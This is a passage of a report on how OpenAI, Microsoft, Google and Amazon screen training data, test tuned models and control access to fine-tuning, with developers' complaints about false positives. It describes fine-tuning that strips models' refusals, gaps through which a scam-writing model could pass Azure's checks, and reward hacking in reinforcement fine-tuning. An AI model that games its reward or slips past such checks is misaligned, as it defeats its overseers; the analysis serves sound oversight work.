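Near the threshold, two equally safe models could also get different results by chance. If each answer in one category has a 5% probability of being unsafe, a model will give ten or fewer unsafe answers out of 200, and so pass, about 58% of the time. Chance might explain some cases like the one in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, where a repeated job failed the test that the original had passed, though a fault at OpenAI is at least as likely there.

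The customer sees the outcome of the safety test in the job record. OpenAI sends a message naming the categories the model failed, and API users can look up `moderation_checks` events, which contain the result for each category and any action OpenAI took. The customer can then add training examples for those categories and try again. For guidance, OpenAI refers customers to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI does not bill customers using reinforcement fine-tuning for the time the safety test takes.

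The test had become a condition of use by autumn 2024. That season, a customer who had been tuning GPT-4o quoted a line from the job record in the post *Fine-tune snapshots still missing sampling permissions after finishing training*: "Usage policy evaluations completed, model is now enabled for sampling". Sampling means getting answers from the model, so OpenAI was withholding tuned models until an evaluation had finished. The unofficial copy of OpenAI's guide from about the same time does not describe the 13 categories or the thresholds.

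Error messages show that OpenAI was testing customers' models category by category by October 2025. That month, customers reported in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* that a test called "refusals_v3" had returned errors while checking their models for hate, illicit content or sexual content. The name suggests that the test measures whether a model still refuses and that it had at least two earlier versions. The full list of 13 categories appears in the June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide.

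OpenAI changes the test without much notice. When the October errors appeared, someone replied that the company had rolled out an update to prevent them. When a customer asked for a release note or change log, the same person said they had nothing further to share. Another customer reported that new jobs were still failing. Without a public history of the test, outsiders cannot match its versions to the attacks researchers published in the meantime.

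### Developers' reports of false positives

Users began complaining about rejected files soon after OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini in 2024. These individual reports cannot establish a false-positive rate, because people whose files passed had no reason to post and outsiders cannot inspect most of the rejected files. Some of those files may have contained content the screen was meant to block.

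In one of the best-documented cases, OpenAI rejected an academic's file for training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. The data included political argument and some crude language, and OpenAI had accepted the same task for GPT-3.5. The academic then got the same error with SemEval 2018, a public collection of Twitter posts that researchers use to train models to recognise which side a writer is on. Anyone can look at this data, so the complaint is easier to assess than most. The posts contain offensive language, but the purpose was to classify it.

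OpenAI's support team replied with general advice to review the file, remove problematic examples and check the rest with the Moderation API. But removing examples would have made the academic's results impossible to compare with earlier work. The academic emailed OpenAI to ask for an exemption and had no answer almost three weeks later, according to *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, which includes the exchange.

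The advice to use the Moderation API did not help others much either. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a customer removed the 17 of 900 examples that the API flagged and still could not train. Another removed every example flagged in any category, which left 6% of the original file, and OpenAI rejected that too. A third used the same method and OpenAI accepted the file. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a developer reported cutting a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it.

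Similar reports continued into 2025. That August, a customer asked in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* whether the fine-tuning screen was stricter than the public moderation API, and whether it added up risk across all the examples in a file. The thread contains no answer from OpenAI.

Both explanations are plausible. In 2023 the Moderation API was one of two screening systems, and customers could not run the other. If OpenAI still works this way, a file can pass the Moderation API but be rejected by the other system. The error message is also consistent with OpenAI rejecting a file for what its examples, taken together, would teach a model.

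The file screen may also check for propaganda, as the tuned-model test does, which would explain why so many of the complaints concern politics. The Moderation API has no propaganda category, so political text could then fail the file screen without being flagged by the API. Besides the academic's data, customers reported trouble with election campaign emails and with lines that merely mentioned politics.

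The public tool also makes mistakes. OpenAI rates it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier finds harmful text without flagging harmless text, with 1 as a perfect score. On OpenAI's public test data from September 2024, the tool scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.747 for illicit content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. OpenAI also warns that such models can be biased about certain demographic groups, and it trained the tool on artificial sentences to reduce the problem. A screen with the same bias would have particular trouble with political text, which often mentions such groups.

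Some reports show inconsistent decisions, which matter even if the files were not as clean as their owners believed. In July 2025, a developer described in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* two jobs run at the same time on the same data, differing only in whether the instructions to the model were labeled "system" or "developer". One job finished, and OpenAI blocked the other for violating its policies. At least one of those decisions was presumably wrong.

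In *Fine-tuning blocked* (October 2025), OpenAI accepted a customer's file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model. The academic had noticed the same pattern a year earlier. OpenAI may be deliberately screening training data more strictly for more capable models, which would be reasonable because those models could do more harm if they stopped refusing requests. It has not announced such a policy.

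The test of the tuned model drew fewer complaints, and these are harder to judge. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked*, a customer reported training GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without trouble, then using the same 1,000 answers for direct preference optimization, paired with 1,000 worse ones. The files passed the screen, but after training OpenAI blocked the model for its "tendency to produce outputs that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The customer insisted that the data had no issues. Both the customer and OpenAI may have been right, because training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

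In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a developer demanded a refund in May 2026 after OpenAI flagged a fine-tuning job for harassment. The developer said the training material, for a specialised programming language, did not contain a single negative word. Because OpenAI's flag names a category of harm, it probably came from the test of the model and not the screening of the file. If so, the contents of the file do not settle whether OpenAI made a mistake. According to the developer, OpenAI's automated support said it had not charged for the failed job.

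Customers objected most that the file screen did not identify the offending lines. To find them, several people split their files into pieces and submitted them one by one. A developer who wanted to build a personal therapy assistant wrote in *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal* that ChatGPT had answered the same prompts. Naming the lines would help honest customers fix their files, but it would also show attackers what the screen misses.

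In late 2024, someone who appears to work at OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a thread about training on images, *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*. OpenAI's system had rejected one customer's pictures of industrial settings. The poster wished for "better precision around which datasets were harmful vs not" and said the company was working on it. In the same post, the poster mentioned a "trust tier" in which OpenAI reviewed the plans of selected partners, large and small, and stressed that nobody could get past the restrictions simply by paying more.

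## Microsoft from 2024: checks on Azure and longer support for older OpenAI models

Microsoft applies its own checks when customers fine-tune OpenAI's models in Microsoft Foundry, Azure's service for building with AI.

On 4 September 2024, 15 days after OpenAI announced its test of tuned models, Microsoft added information on safety evaluations of tuned models to its privacy documentation. The evaluations may have started earlier, because the same update covered several other features. Microsoft wrote that advanced tuned models bring greater risks, such as harmful content and manipulation, and it based the checks on its own responsible-AI standard. It cited no attack. The checks may instead have come from the opening of GPT-4o to fine-tuning, which both companies were doing at around that time, although research from 2023 may have influenced the design of the checks.

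### How the two checks work

Azure checks the training data as it imports the file. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, it looks for four types of harm: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If the data score above a set severity, the job fails, the error message lists the harm types, and the customer isn't charged.

Microsoft has not published that severity. The best guide is probably Azure's content filter, which checks prompts and answers when a model is in use and rates their severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default it blocks medium and high and allows low, according to *Content filtering with Azure AI Studio*, a Microsoft blog post from 2024. If the training check uses the same cut-off, customers can train on low-severity material.

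Microsoft also has not said how many flagged examples a file may contain. Its description suggests that it allows none, whereas OpenAI appears to allow a few. A limit of zero would make false positives common in large files.

Azure's error messages have not always shown customers which lines were flagged. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, described trying to tune GPT-4o on conversations that included passages from films and television. Azure rejected the file for violence, and its message had a heading for the harmful lines but listed none. Cohen then removed every conversation that OpenAI's Moderation API flagged, and Azure rejected the rest for the same reason. Cohen suspected a mismatch between Microsoft and OpenAI, but OpenAI's own file screen also rejects files that its Moderation API passes. The Moderation API therefore seems to be a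 poor guide to whether either company will accept a file.

By February 2025 the message had more detail. The one Ayala posted included "violence (70)", which probably means 70 flagged lines, and a space for sample line numbers, though the post shows none. It was about the validation file, which holds the examples a customer sets aside to measure progress, so Azure checks that file too.

After training, Azure tests the tuned model before the customer can deploy it. It simulates conversations with the model and scores the answers for the same four harm types. If too many answers are harmful, Azure blocks the model, tells the customer which harm types it found and does not charge for the training run. Microsoft tests its base models the same way.

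Microsoft explains how it produces such conversations in its notes on Foundry's safety evaluations, which customers can also run on their own products. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o sends the product prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Another GPT-4o model labels each answer very low, low, medium or high and gives its reasoning. The check on tuned models also uses Azure's built-in safety metrics, so it probably works in much the same way.

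The tool reports a defect rate, which is the share of answers above a chosen severity. Suppose 12 of 200 answers score medium or high, including two that score high. The defect rate is 6% if medium answers count as harmful and 1% if only high ones do. A pass mark therefore needs both a severity threshold and an acceptable rate, and Microsoft has published neither for tuned models.

Microsoft compared the automated labels with people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 7, using 500 short English texts for each type of harm. It counted exact matches, matches within one level and matches within two. On all three measures, the labels matched people's ratings more often for sexual content and self-harm than for violence and hate. Microsoft gave no percentages. Matching within two levels is a weak test, since two raters choosing at random would do so 53% of the time. The human raters' guidelines also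 differed somewhat from the model's.

The tool works best in English. Its measure of hate covers some groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity or nationality, but not disability, sexuality or religion. If the check on tuned models has the same gaps, it could pass a model that has become abusive about religion, or one that has stopped refusing harmful requests mainly in Polish. Microsoft tells customers who use the tool to have a person review the results before they release a product, but in the fine-tuning service Azure decides automatically whether a model passes.

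Azure runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure OpenAI resource. It stores no training data for this purpose and keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. This protects customers' privacy but leaves Microsoft little to examine if a customer disputes the result. The uploaded training file stays encrypted in the customer's own part of Azure until the customer deletes it. Customers who choose cheaper "global" training have less control over location because Azure copies the data and weights to whichever region runs the training, according to Microsoft's fine-tuning guide.

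### Differences from OpenAI's checks

OpenAI and Microsoft check many of the same base models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in the same order.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Categories in the data check | No published list for text files | Four harm types |
| What the customer learns if the file fails | That the file has too many violating examples or would produce a violating model | The harm types and, by 2025, apparently the number of flagged lines |
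| Categories in the test of the tuned model | 13 | The same four harm types |
| What the customer learns if the model fails | The failed categories, with a result for each category available through the API | The failed harm types |
| What remains unpublished | The limit on flagged examples, the test prompts and the pass thresholds | The severity cut-offs, the test prompts and the acceptable rate of harmful answers |

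Microsoft is more open than OpenAI about the data check. A customer who knows that a file failed for violence can at least look for violent lines, while OpenAI's customers have had to split their files and submit the pieces to find the problem.

OpenAI's test of the tuned model covers more kinds of harm than Microsoft's. OpenAI's 13 categories include illicit acts, while none of Microsoft's four clearly includes fraud or malicious software. Microsoft's definition of violence includes descriptions of weapons, so its test may catch some dangerous answers about them. But a customer could train a model to write convincing scam letters that contain no violent, sexual or hateful language, and neither Azure check, as Microsoft describes them, is designed to detect this.

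The same definition covers any language about physically injuring or killing someone, which includes a lot of film dialogue, news and history. Azure's data check is therefore likely to reject some harmless files because of their subject, and also to pass some harmful files on subjects that are not on the list.

### Exemptions, content filters and abuse monitoring

Microsoft has published no way for customers to apply for an exemption from either check. It sets the thresholds, and a customer's filter settings do not affect them. Microsoft has two application forms, one for turning content filters partly or fully off and one for changing abuse monitoring, but both are open only to customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. As Ayala's case showed, permission to modify the filters does not extend to the training check.

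Microsoft has a good reason to keep the checks separate. When a customer has the filters off and no human review, few barriers remain except the model's own refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. The fixed rule is harder on customers like Ayala, who have a legitimate use for violent examples. Microsoft could let such files through and rely on the test of the tuned model, but that test covers only four harm types.

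Azure's content filters apply by default to tuned models in use. Microsoft says the filters cover the four harm types, protected material such as song lyrics, and prompts designed to override a model's instructions. Every customer can adjust the severity at which the filters act, but in 2024 customers needed approval to block only high-severity content or to turn the filters off.

Microsoft uses abuse monitoring on Azure to enforce its code of conduct. In November 2024 it updated its privacy documentation to describe AI models that review prompts and answers. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employees who review flagged material are located there. If Microsoft finds abuse, it can slow down or suspend the customer's access.

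If a customer has approval for modified monitoring, Microsoft does not store prompts and answers for human review, but automated review may continue. If Microsoft detects severe or recurring abuse, it may ask the customer to accept human review again or face limits on access. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. It may set stricter conditions for turning off monitoring on some advanced models.

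Abuse monitoring is probably Azure's most important control on a fine-tuned model that helps with fraud, because the code of conduct covers harms that the content filters don't. However, Microsoft is least likely to recognise misuse by customers who have opted out of human review.

### Which OpenAI models customers can tune on Azure

Azure kept accepting new fine-tuning customers for some OpenAI models after OpenAI had stopped. On 21 May 2026, the only requirements in Microsoft's guide were an Azure subscription, which anyone could create for free, and the right role within the customer's own organisation. On 2 June, Microsoft (2026) invited developers to try a fine-tuning tier with no hosting fees.

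The evidence for later months is thinner. On 30 October 2026, Microsoft's *AI on Azure* still presented fine-tuning in Foundry as one of several ways to train a model, and no headline on Microsoft's Foundry blog from 24 September to 5 November announced an end to it. Neither source specifically covers new customers' access to fine-tuning for OpenAI's models. Azure clearly let new customers fine-tune these models in early June, and it probably still did in the autumn for any that Microsoft had not retired.

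The table combines the May 2026 guide, a retirement schedule from February and the access rules for GPT-5 from the end of May.

| Model | Training method | Who may train it | When training ends | When tuned models stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Supervised; for GPT-4o also direct preference optimization | Customers who were already tuning them on Azure by 31 March 2026 | Not before the end of September 2026 | 31 March 2027 |
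| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Supervised and direct preference optimization | Any Azure customer | When Microsoft retires the base model | A year after training ends |
| o4-mini | Reinforcement | Any Azure customer | When Microsoft retires the base model | A year after training ends |
| GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Customers whom Microsoft approves | Not in the February schedule | Not in the February schedule |
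| gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) | Supervised, in public preview | Any Azure customer | Not in the February schedule | Not in the February schedule |

A company that OpenAI no longer accepted for fine-tuning could therefore still fine-tune GPT-4.1 on Azure, where Microsoft's checks would apply instead of OpenAI's.

Microsoft had been trying to attract such customers since before the closure. In February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, announced that existing customers could keep training the two models. New customers had until 31 March to join them, and the post invited developers to bring their training data and reuse their OpenAI code. According to the post, Microsoft would be the only provider of fine-tuning for the two models from April. The post said training would end no earlier than 31 September,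 a date that does not exist, so Microsoft presumably meant 30 September.

Microsoft extended support for commercial reasons. Hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two models, and Microsoft wanted to give them more time. Its post did not mention safety or any research on attacks. Keeping old models available probably adds little danger, since stronger ones are on sale, but each tuned version still in use needs monitoring.

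Azure's customers can also keep their tuned models longer. OpenAI turns off tuned models when it retires the base model, according to a notice quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves OpenAI's API, 11 weeks before Azure's cut-off. The gap may be much wider for GPT-4.1 nano. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) gives 23 October 2026 as OpenAI's shutdown date for that model, including tuned versions, while Microsoft promises a year of use after training ends.

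Microsoft has made o4-mini easier to tune. It announced reinforcement fine-tuning of the model in May 2025 (Microsoft, *Announcing new fine-tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry*, 2025). On 16 April 2026, it added cheaper global training, which customers could start from 13 Azure regions, and let them use the three GPT-4.1 models as graders (Microsoft, 2026).

The same announcement warned about reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. It advised customers to read the model's answers during training and to give partial credit for several qualities, including safety. This leaves an important safeguard to the customer, who writes the grader. Microsoft's description of its data check mentions training data but not graders, so for reinforcement jobs much depends on the test of the finished model.

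GPT-5 is the only OpenAI model on the list that requires individual approval for every customer. Microsoft (2025) announced support for reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 that December. On 30 May, Microsoft (2026) moved it from private preview to "gated GA" (general availability with an approval requirement). Customers request access through Foundry's model catalogue. Those approved get stronger compliance guarantees and a service-level agreement, which is a contractual promise about reliability.

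Microsoft did not publish the criteria for approval or give a safety reason for requiring it. The requirement could just as well be a way to ration computing capacity or to select customers who can design a good grader. It resembles OpenAI's decision in 2023 to take applications for GPT-4 fine-tuning while leaving GPT-3.5 open to everyone. Microsoft still offered fine-tuning for newer models than OpenAI, whose own list ended with models from April 2025.

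The newest OpenAI model in Microsoft's May 2026 list was GPT-5, released in August 2025. By the end of September, Microsoft was selling GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol for ordinary use (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*).

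## Google and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026: fine-tuning through cloud platforms

Google has sold fine-tuning since 2023, when customers could tune PaLM 2, Gemini's predecessor. Until May 2025, customers could tune Gemini through both the Gemini API, a service for developers, and Vertex AI, Google Cloud's AI platform for businesses. Anthropic is known to have opened only one model to fine-tuning, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud.

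### The end of tuning in the Gemini API

By May 2025, Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 was the only model that customers could still tune through the Gemini API. Google retired it that month without making a newer model tunable there. At least one customer, angusma, learned of this when a job failed. In *Google disabled createTunedModel action?*, angusma wrote that they had been tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash until a few days earlier and could find no other model that accepted tuning. Someone replied that the API no longer offered tuning and recommended Vertex AI.

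Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025) explains that after the retirement "we no longer have a model available which supports fine-tuning", but adds, "We plan to bring fine-tuning support back in the future." Google asked developers to write on its forum if fine-tuning mattered to them. In November 2025, six months after the withdrawal, the plan still had no date.

Google's explanation covers the loss of the old model but not the lack of a tunable successor, and it doesn't mention safety or published attacks. Google kept selling tuning on Vertex AI after the withdrawal, so customers could still tune Gemini there. In June 2025 it released supervised fine-tuning on that platform for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer and more capable model.

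### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3

By December 2025, Google Cloud also offered supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable model of its generation. The other tunable models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. Customers could train on text, images, audio, video and documents. A training file could hold up to 10 million text examples, or 300,000 examples that included other media.

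Google added direct preference optimization for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite. A post on its forum, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, recommended first training the model on good answers, then refining it with pairs of better and worse answers.

According to Google Cloud, a supervised fine-tuning job trains an adapter, a relatively small set of additional parameters that the tuned model uses together with the original ones. An adapter can still weaken refusals because it can change the model's answer to any prompt.

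Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 but offered no tuning for any Gemini 3 model for six months. Customers who had built products on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 therefore had no tunable Gemini 3 model to move to. One customer wrote in the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that they were running a service on tuned versions of 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down on 17 June 2026. In April, Google Cloud (2026) postponed the retirement of 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite to 16 October.

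Google began to open Gemini 3 to fine-tuning on 20 May 2026, with a limited preview for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, its cheapest model. Some customers couldn't work out how to join. In *Allowlist request*, Dev_Team1 wrote that they had a training file ready for a product that conducts real-time interviews, but only the 2.5 models appeared in the tuning menu. The reply referred them to a sales representative or another forum. The founder of TypeScience, a company that classifies personalities, had already tuned 2.5 Flash and asked in *Request* whether startups could get early access to tuning for Gemini 3.1.

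The limited preview lasted about a month. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record each step up to 23 November. The platform absorbed Vertex AI in April.

| Model | On general sale | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 May 2026 | Limited preview 20 May, public preview 22 June, general release 19 October | Preview, by August |
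| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | Public preview 22 June, general release 19 October | Public preview 15 June |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July | General release 19 October | None announced |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 July, 13 August | None announced | None announced |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | General release 20 November | None announced |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Still in preview in November | None announced | None announced |
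| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | 13 October to 18 November | None announced | None announced |

By late November 2026, four Gemini 3 models were open to supervised fine-tuning, all from the faster and cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite lines. Google had not opened any Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 4 model. It skipped 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, and opened 3.8 Flash for fine-tuning 11 weeks after that model went on sale.

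Access to the four models appears to be self-serve, because Google Cloud states when a product requires an allowlist, as it does for several of its cybersecurity models, and mentions no such requirement for the general release of tuning. Customers have to run training jobs in the United States or the European Union, but since 2 November they have been able to use the tuned models through Google's global service. Using a tuned Gemini 3 model costs 1.5 times as much as using its base model, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

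The change left customers who had tuned 2.5 Pro without a direct replacement. They could tune a Flash model or use a Pro model without tuning. A 2026 Flash model may well perform better than 2.5 Pro did, but customers have to train it and check the results again. Google released tuning for Gemini 3 three days after the date it had set for retiring the 2.5 models, although the public preview had given customers almost four months to prepare.

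### Google's safeguards

Google has two sets of rules against misuse, its Acceptable Use Policy and its Prohibited Use Policy for generative AI. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes how the company enforces them. Google uses automated classifiers to detect possible abuse. If they flag something suspicious, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation. Google may suspend or end the customer's access if the customer does not fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

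The process covers all of Google's generative AI services. That presumably includes tuned models, though Google does not mention them.

Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract, are exempt from this prompt logging by default. Google knows who these customers are and can hold them to the contract. But tuning can accidentally remove a model's refusals, which the contract doesn't prevent, and Google's employees would be less likely to notice without logged prompts.

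Google monitors its most advanced models, which it calls Google Frontier Models, more closely than others. It may log both prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and it stores the logs in the customer's own part of the cloud. The group includes Gemini 4 Neon but none of the tunable Gemini 3 models, so a tuned Gemini 3.8 Flash gets ordinary monitoring even if training has weakened its refusals.

Since 11 November 2026, a company that resells Gemini or builds it into a product for many users has been able to attach an anonymous user identifier to each request. If one user breaks the rules, Google can act against that person instead of cutting off the whole project. Google announced the identifiers for Gemini in general, but they could be useful for a tuned model with thousands of users.

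Google's content filters can also catch some harmful answers, but the company publishes much less about what happens before a customer starts using a tuned model.

Unlike Microsoft, Google does not describe any screening of training data for harmful content or any safety test that a tuned model must pass. Its instructions for training data cover the format and size of the file, and Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. After a successful reinforcement job, the service deploys the last version of the model for the customer to use.

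Google may run checks that it has not published. The safety mitigations that the Future of Life Institute recorded for Gemini 2.0 Flash may have been only the content filters and abuse monitoring. Until Google publishes its checks, customers cannot assume that it will catch a model whose refusals have weakened. Customers who think to test for this themselves can write their own scoring instructions in the optional evaluation.

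By default, Google saves a copy of the model after each pass through the training data. Google Cloud's sample output shows a separate address for each copy, so a customer can use it like a finished model. Google has not said whether it checks these copies, whereas OpenAI checks the intermediate versions from paused reinforcement fine-tuning jobs.

Reinforcement fine-tuning gives customers even more freedom. They can combine up to 16 graders, each with its own weight, and scores run from −1 to 1. For example, a customer training a model to write database queries might give a weight of 0.7 to whether the query works and 0.3 to how clearly the model explains it. An answer that scores 1 for the query and −0.5 for the explanation would then get 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55. Neither grader rewards the model for refusing a dangerous request. The customer could add one that does, but Google does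 not say that customers have to.

A grader can compare the model's answer with a correct one, get a rating from a Gemini model, or run the customer's Python code in a closed environment. The customer can also run the grader as a program on Cloud Run, Google's software hosting service. The tuning service then sends the model's answers to that program and gets scores back. Google could look at which answers scored well, but the scoring rule would be in the customer's program.

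### Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic announced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude 3 models, in July 2024. The service began as a preview in one US region of Amazon Bedrock, and Amazon made it generally available that November. Anthropic said its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs.

This was a strong claim to make nine months after researchers had shown how cheaply fine-tuning could override the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic published no measurements with the announcement, so outsiders had no figures to judge it by. The claim may still have been true, since a developer can design a training method to preserve refusals.

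Under Amazon's rules, a fine-tuning job may fail because of the model's responses, which suggests that Amazon checks how a tuned Haiku behaves. Amazon did not publish categories or pass marks for this check, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft have published some of theirs. Once the model is in use, Anthropic depends on Amazon to notice when a customer breaks its rules. With Gemini, Google itself makes the model, trains the customer's version and monitors its use.

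Claude 3 Haiku was the only Claude model on Amazon's June 2026 list, but the list does not show whether a new customer could still train it in December. It would be unwise to assume so, because the model was more than two years old.

No Claude model after Claude 3 Haiku is known to have become tunable. Between 28 May and 9 November 2026, Google Cloud added nine Claude models to its platform, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5.2, and announced no tuning for any of them. One was Claude Haiku 5.5, a much later model in the same line of small models as Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic is not known to have explained why it stopped at Claude 3 Haiku.

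Amazon has opened more of its own Nova models to fine-tuning. Customers can use supervised fine-tuning on Nova Micro, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, which range from a small text model to a much more capable model that also handles images and video. In December 2025 Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock, starting with Nova 2 Lite, and later extended it to open-weight models. Bedrock customers could therefore already fine-tune models that were larger or newer than Haiku.

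### Two developers' choices

In 2025 Google let customers tune the top Gemini 2.5 model, while the only Claude model open to tuning was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of an older family. The gap in size has since narrowed, because Google has so far opened only Flash and Flash-Lite models from Gemini 3. But the gap in age has grown, since Google customers in late November 2026 could tune a model released that September, while Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024.

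Neither company has explained its choice of models in any detail or linked it to attacks on fine-tuning. Google has given a reason only for the Gemini API, where it cited the retirement of an old model.

Both companies offer less restricted models to some customers whose work runs into refusals, so these customers do not need to fine-tune a model themselves. Since September 2026, organisations that pass Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program have been able to use four Claude models on Google Cloud for defensive security work, with some of the usual restrictions lifted. Google offers special versions of its own models for the same kind of work, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, only to customers it has approved. In both cases, the developer decides which refusals to relax and which customers get access.

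This makes Google's position on Gemini 3.8 Flash look inconsistent, because a customer needs approval to use the cybersecurity version but apparently not to fine-tune the ordinary one. Fine-tuning could not easily reproduce all of Google's specialised training. But if it weakens refusals in 3.8 Flash as it did in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a customer without approval could end up with a model that refuses less than Google intended. How likely this is depends on checks that Google has not described.

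## OpenAI from December 2024: applications, identity checks and enforcement of usage rules

OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2024 through a research programme that organisations had to apply to join. Five months later it opened the method to any organisation that had passed an identity check.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning by application

OpenAI's *12 Days*, a record of daily announcements, lists the reinforcement fine-tuning research programme under the second day. OpenAI invited research institutions, universities and businesses to apply, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Launches Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program on Day Two of Presentation Series* (2024). The Decoder reported that participants would get early access and give feedback before a wider release, which OpenAI planned for early 2025.

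The first users fine-tuned o1-mini, a small model that reasons through a problem before answering. Thomson Reuters fine-tuned it as a legal assistant. A researcher at Berkeley Lab used data from hundreds of scientific papers to fine-tune it to identify the gene causing a patient's rare disease from their symptoms. That fine-tuned model reached up to 45% accuracy and beat the larger o1.

OpenAI gave no safety reason for requiring applications, and the product was unfinished. In *AMA on the 17th of December with OpenAI's API Team*, a question session on the company's forum, staff said they were still working out details for a guide and that people outside the programme would not see which graders were available until a broader launch. OpenAI also usually started with applicants, as it had with GPT-4 fine-tuning a year earlier.

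### An identity check for o4-mini but not for GPT-4.1 nano

On 8 May 2025, OpenAI's Karan Sharma announced in *Fine-tuning updates* that "verified organizations" could start reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini. It was the first OpenAI reasoning model open to tuning outside the test programme. Accordance, an early tester, had improved its model's performance on tax and accounting work by 40%.

In the same post, Sharma announced supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's fastest and cheapest model, with no verification requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* also mentioned verification only for reinforcement fine-tuning. A paying customer could therefore fine-tune GPT-4.1 nano without showing OpenAI an identity document.

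The difference probably had more to do with the models than with the training methods. OpenAI had introduced the identity check in April. According to a customer's summary in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, customers on the three lowest paid tiers could not use o4-mini without verification. Those on the top two tiers could use it unverified, but could not watch summaries of its reasoning as it worked. For most customers, then, tuning o4-mini required the same check as using it. Tuning added a requirement only for customers on the top two tiers, and a customer could reach the highest tier by spending $1,000.

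Published attacks on fine-tuning are an unlikely cause of the identity check, because the 2023 attacks used supervised fine-tuning, which OpenAI left open for GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI may have thought nano too weak to be worth protecting. But it also required verification for ordinary use of an image generator and, later, several GPT-5 models, which looks like a general rule for new and valuable models.

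Reinforcement fine-tuning had other limits that could slow an attacker. Training cost $100 an hour, and by default even a customer on the highest tier could run only four jobs a day. One user ran about the smallest job possible, with 14 training prompts and six validation prompts, and it took two hours. Most of that time went on preparation and the safety test.

Graders also had to run inside OpenAI's systems. Customers could write them in Python, but the code had no internet access. OpenAI could therefore inspect the whole scoring rule, whereas Google lets customers keep theirs in a separate program. When a developer asked to use a grader on their own server, Sharma replied that OpenAI did not support this yet but would consider it, so OpenAI probably did not regard the limit as an important safeguard.

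### How organisation verification works

OpenAI published its rules for verifying organisations in April 2025. A developer needed a government-issued identity document from a country where OpenAI offers its service. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* noted that not every organisation was eligible.

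An outside company, Persona, checks users' identities. It compares the ID document with official databases and a selfie, and looks for signs that a live person took the selfie. One user who wanted to try reinforcement fine-tuning in mid-2025 uploaded photographs of their ID and face and got approval immediately.

Other customers had more trouble with verification. In the continuation of *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, someone who had been a customer since the first paid accounts complained that they couldn't use the newest tools. Their organisation later showed as verified, although they had done nothing more. Earlier in the thread, someone whose blurry driving licence had failed the check kept getting the same expired link when they tried again. Persona's support team referred another customer back to OpenAI, whose support chat had not answered for days.

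The rules have since become stricter. In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person could verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts could lead to a block. The page no longer mentioned the earlier 90-day interval, which would have allowed one document to verify five organisations within a year (on days 1, 91, 181, 271 and 361).

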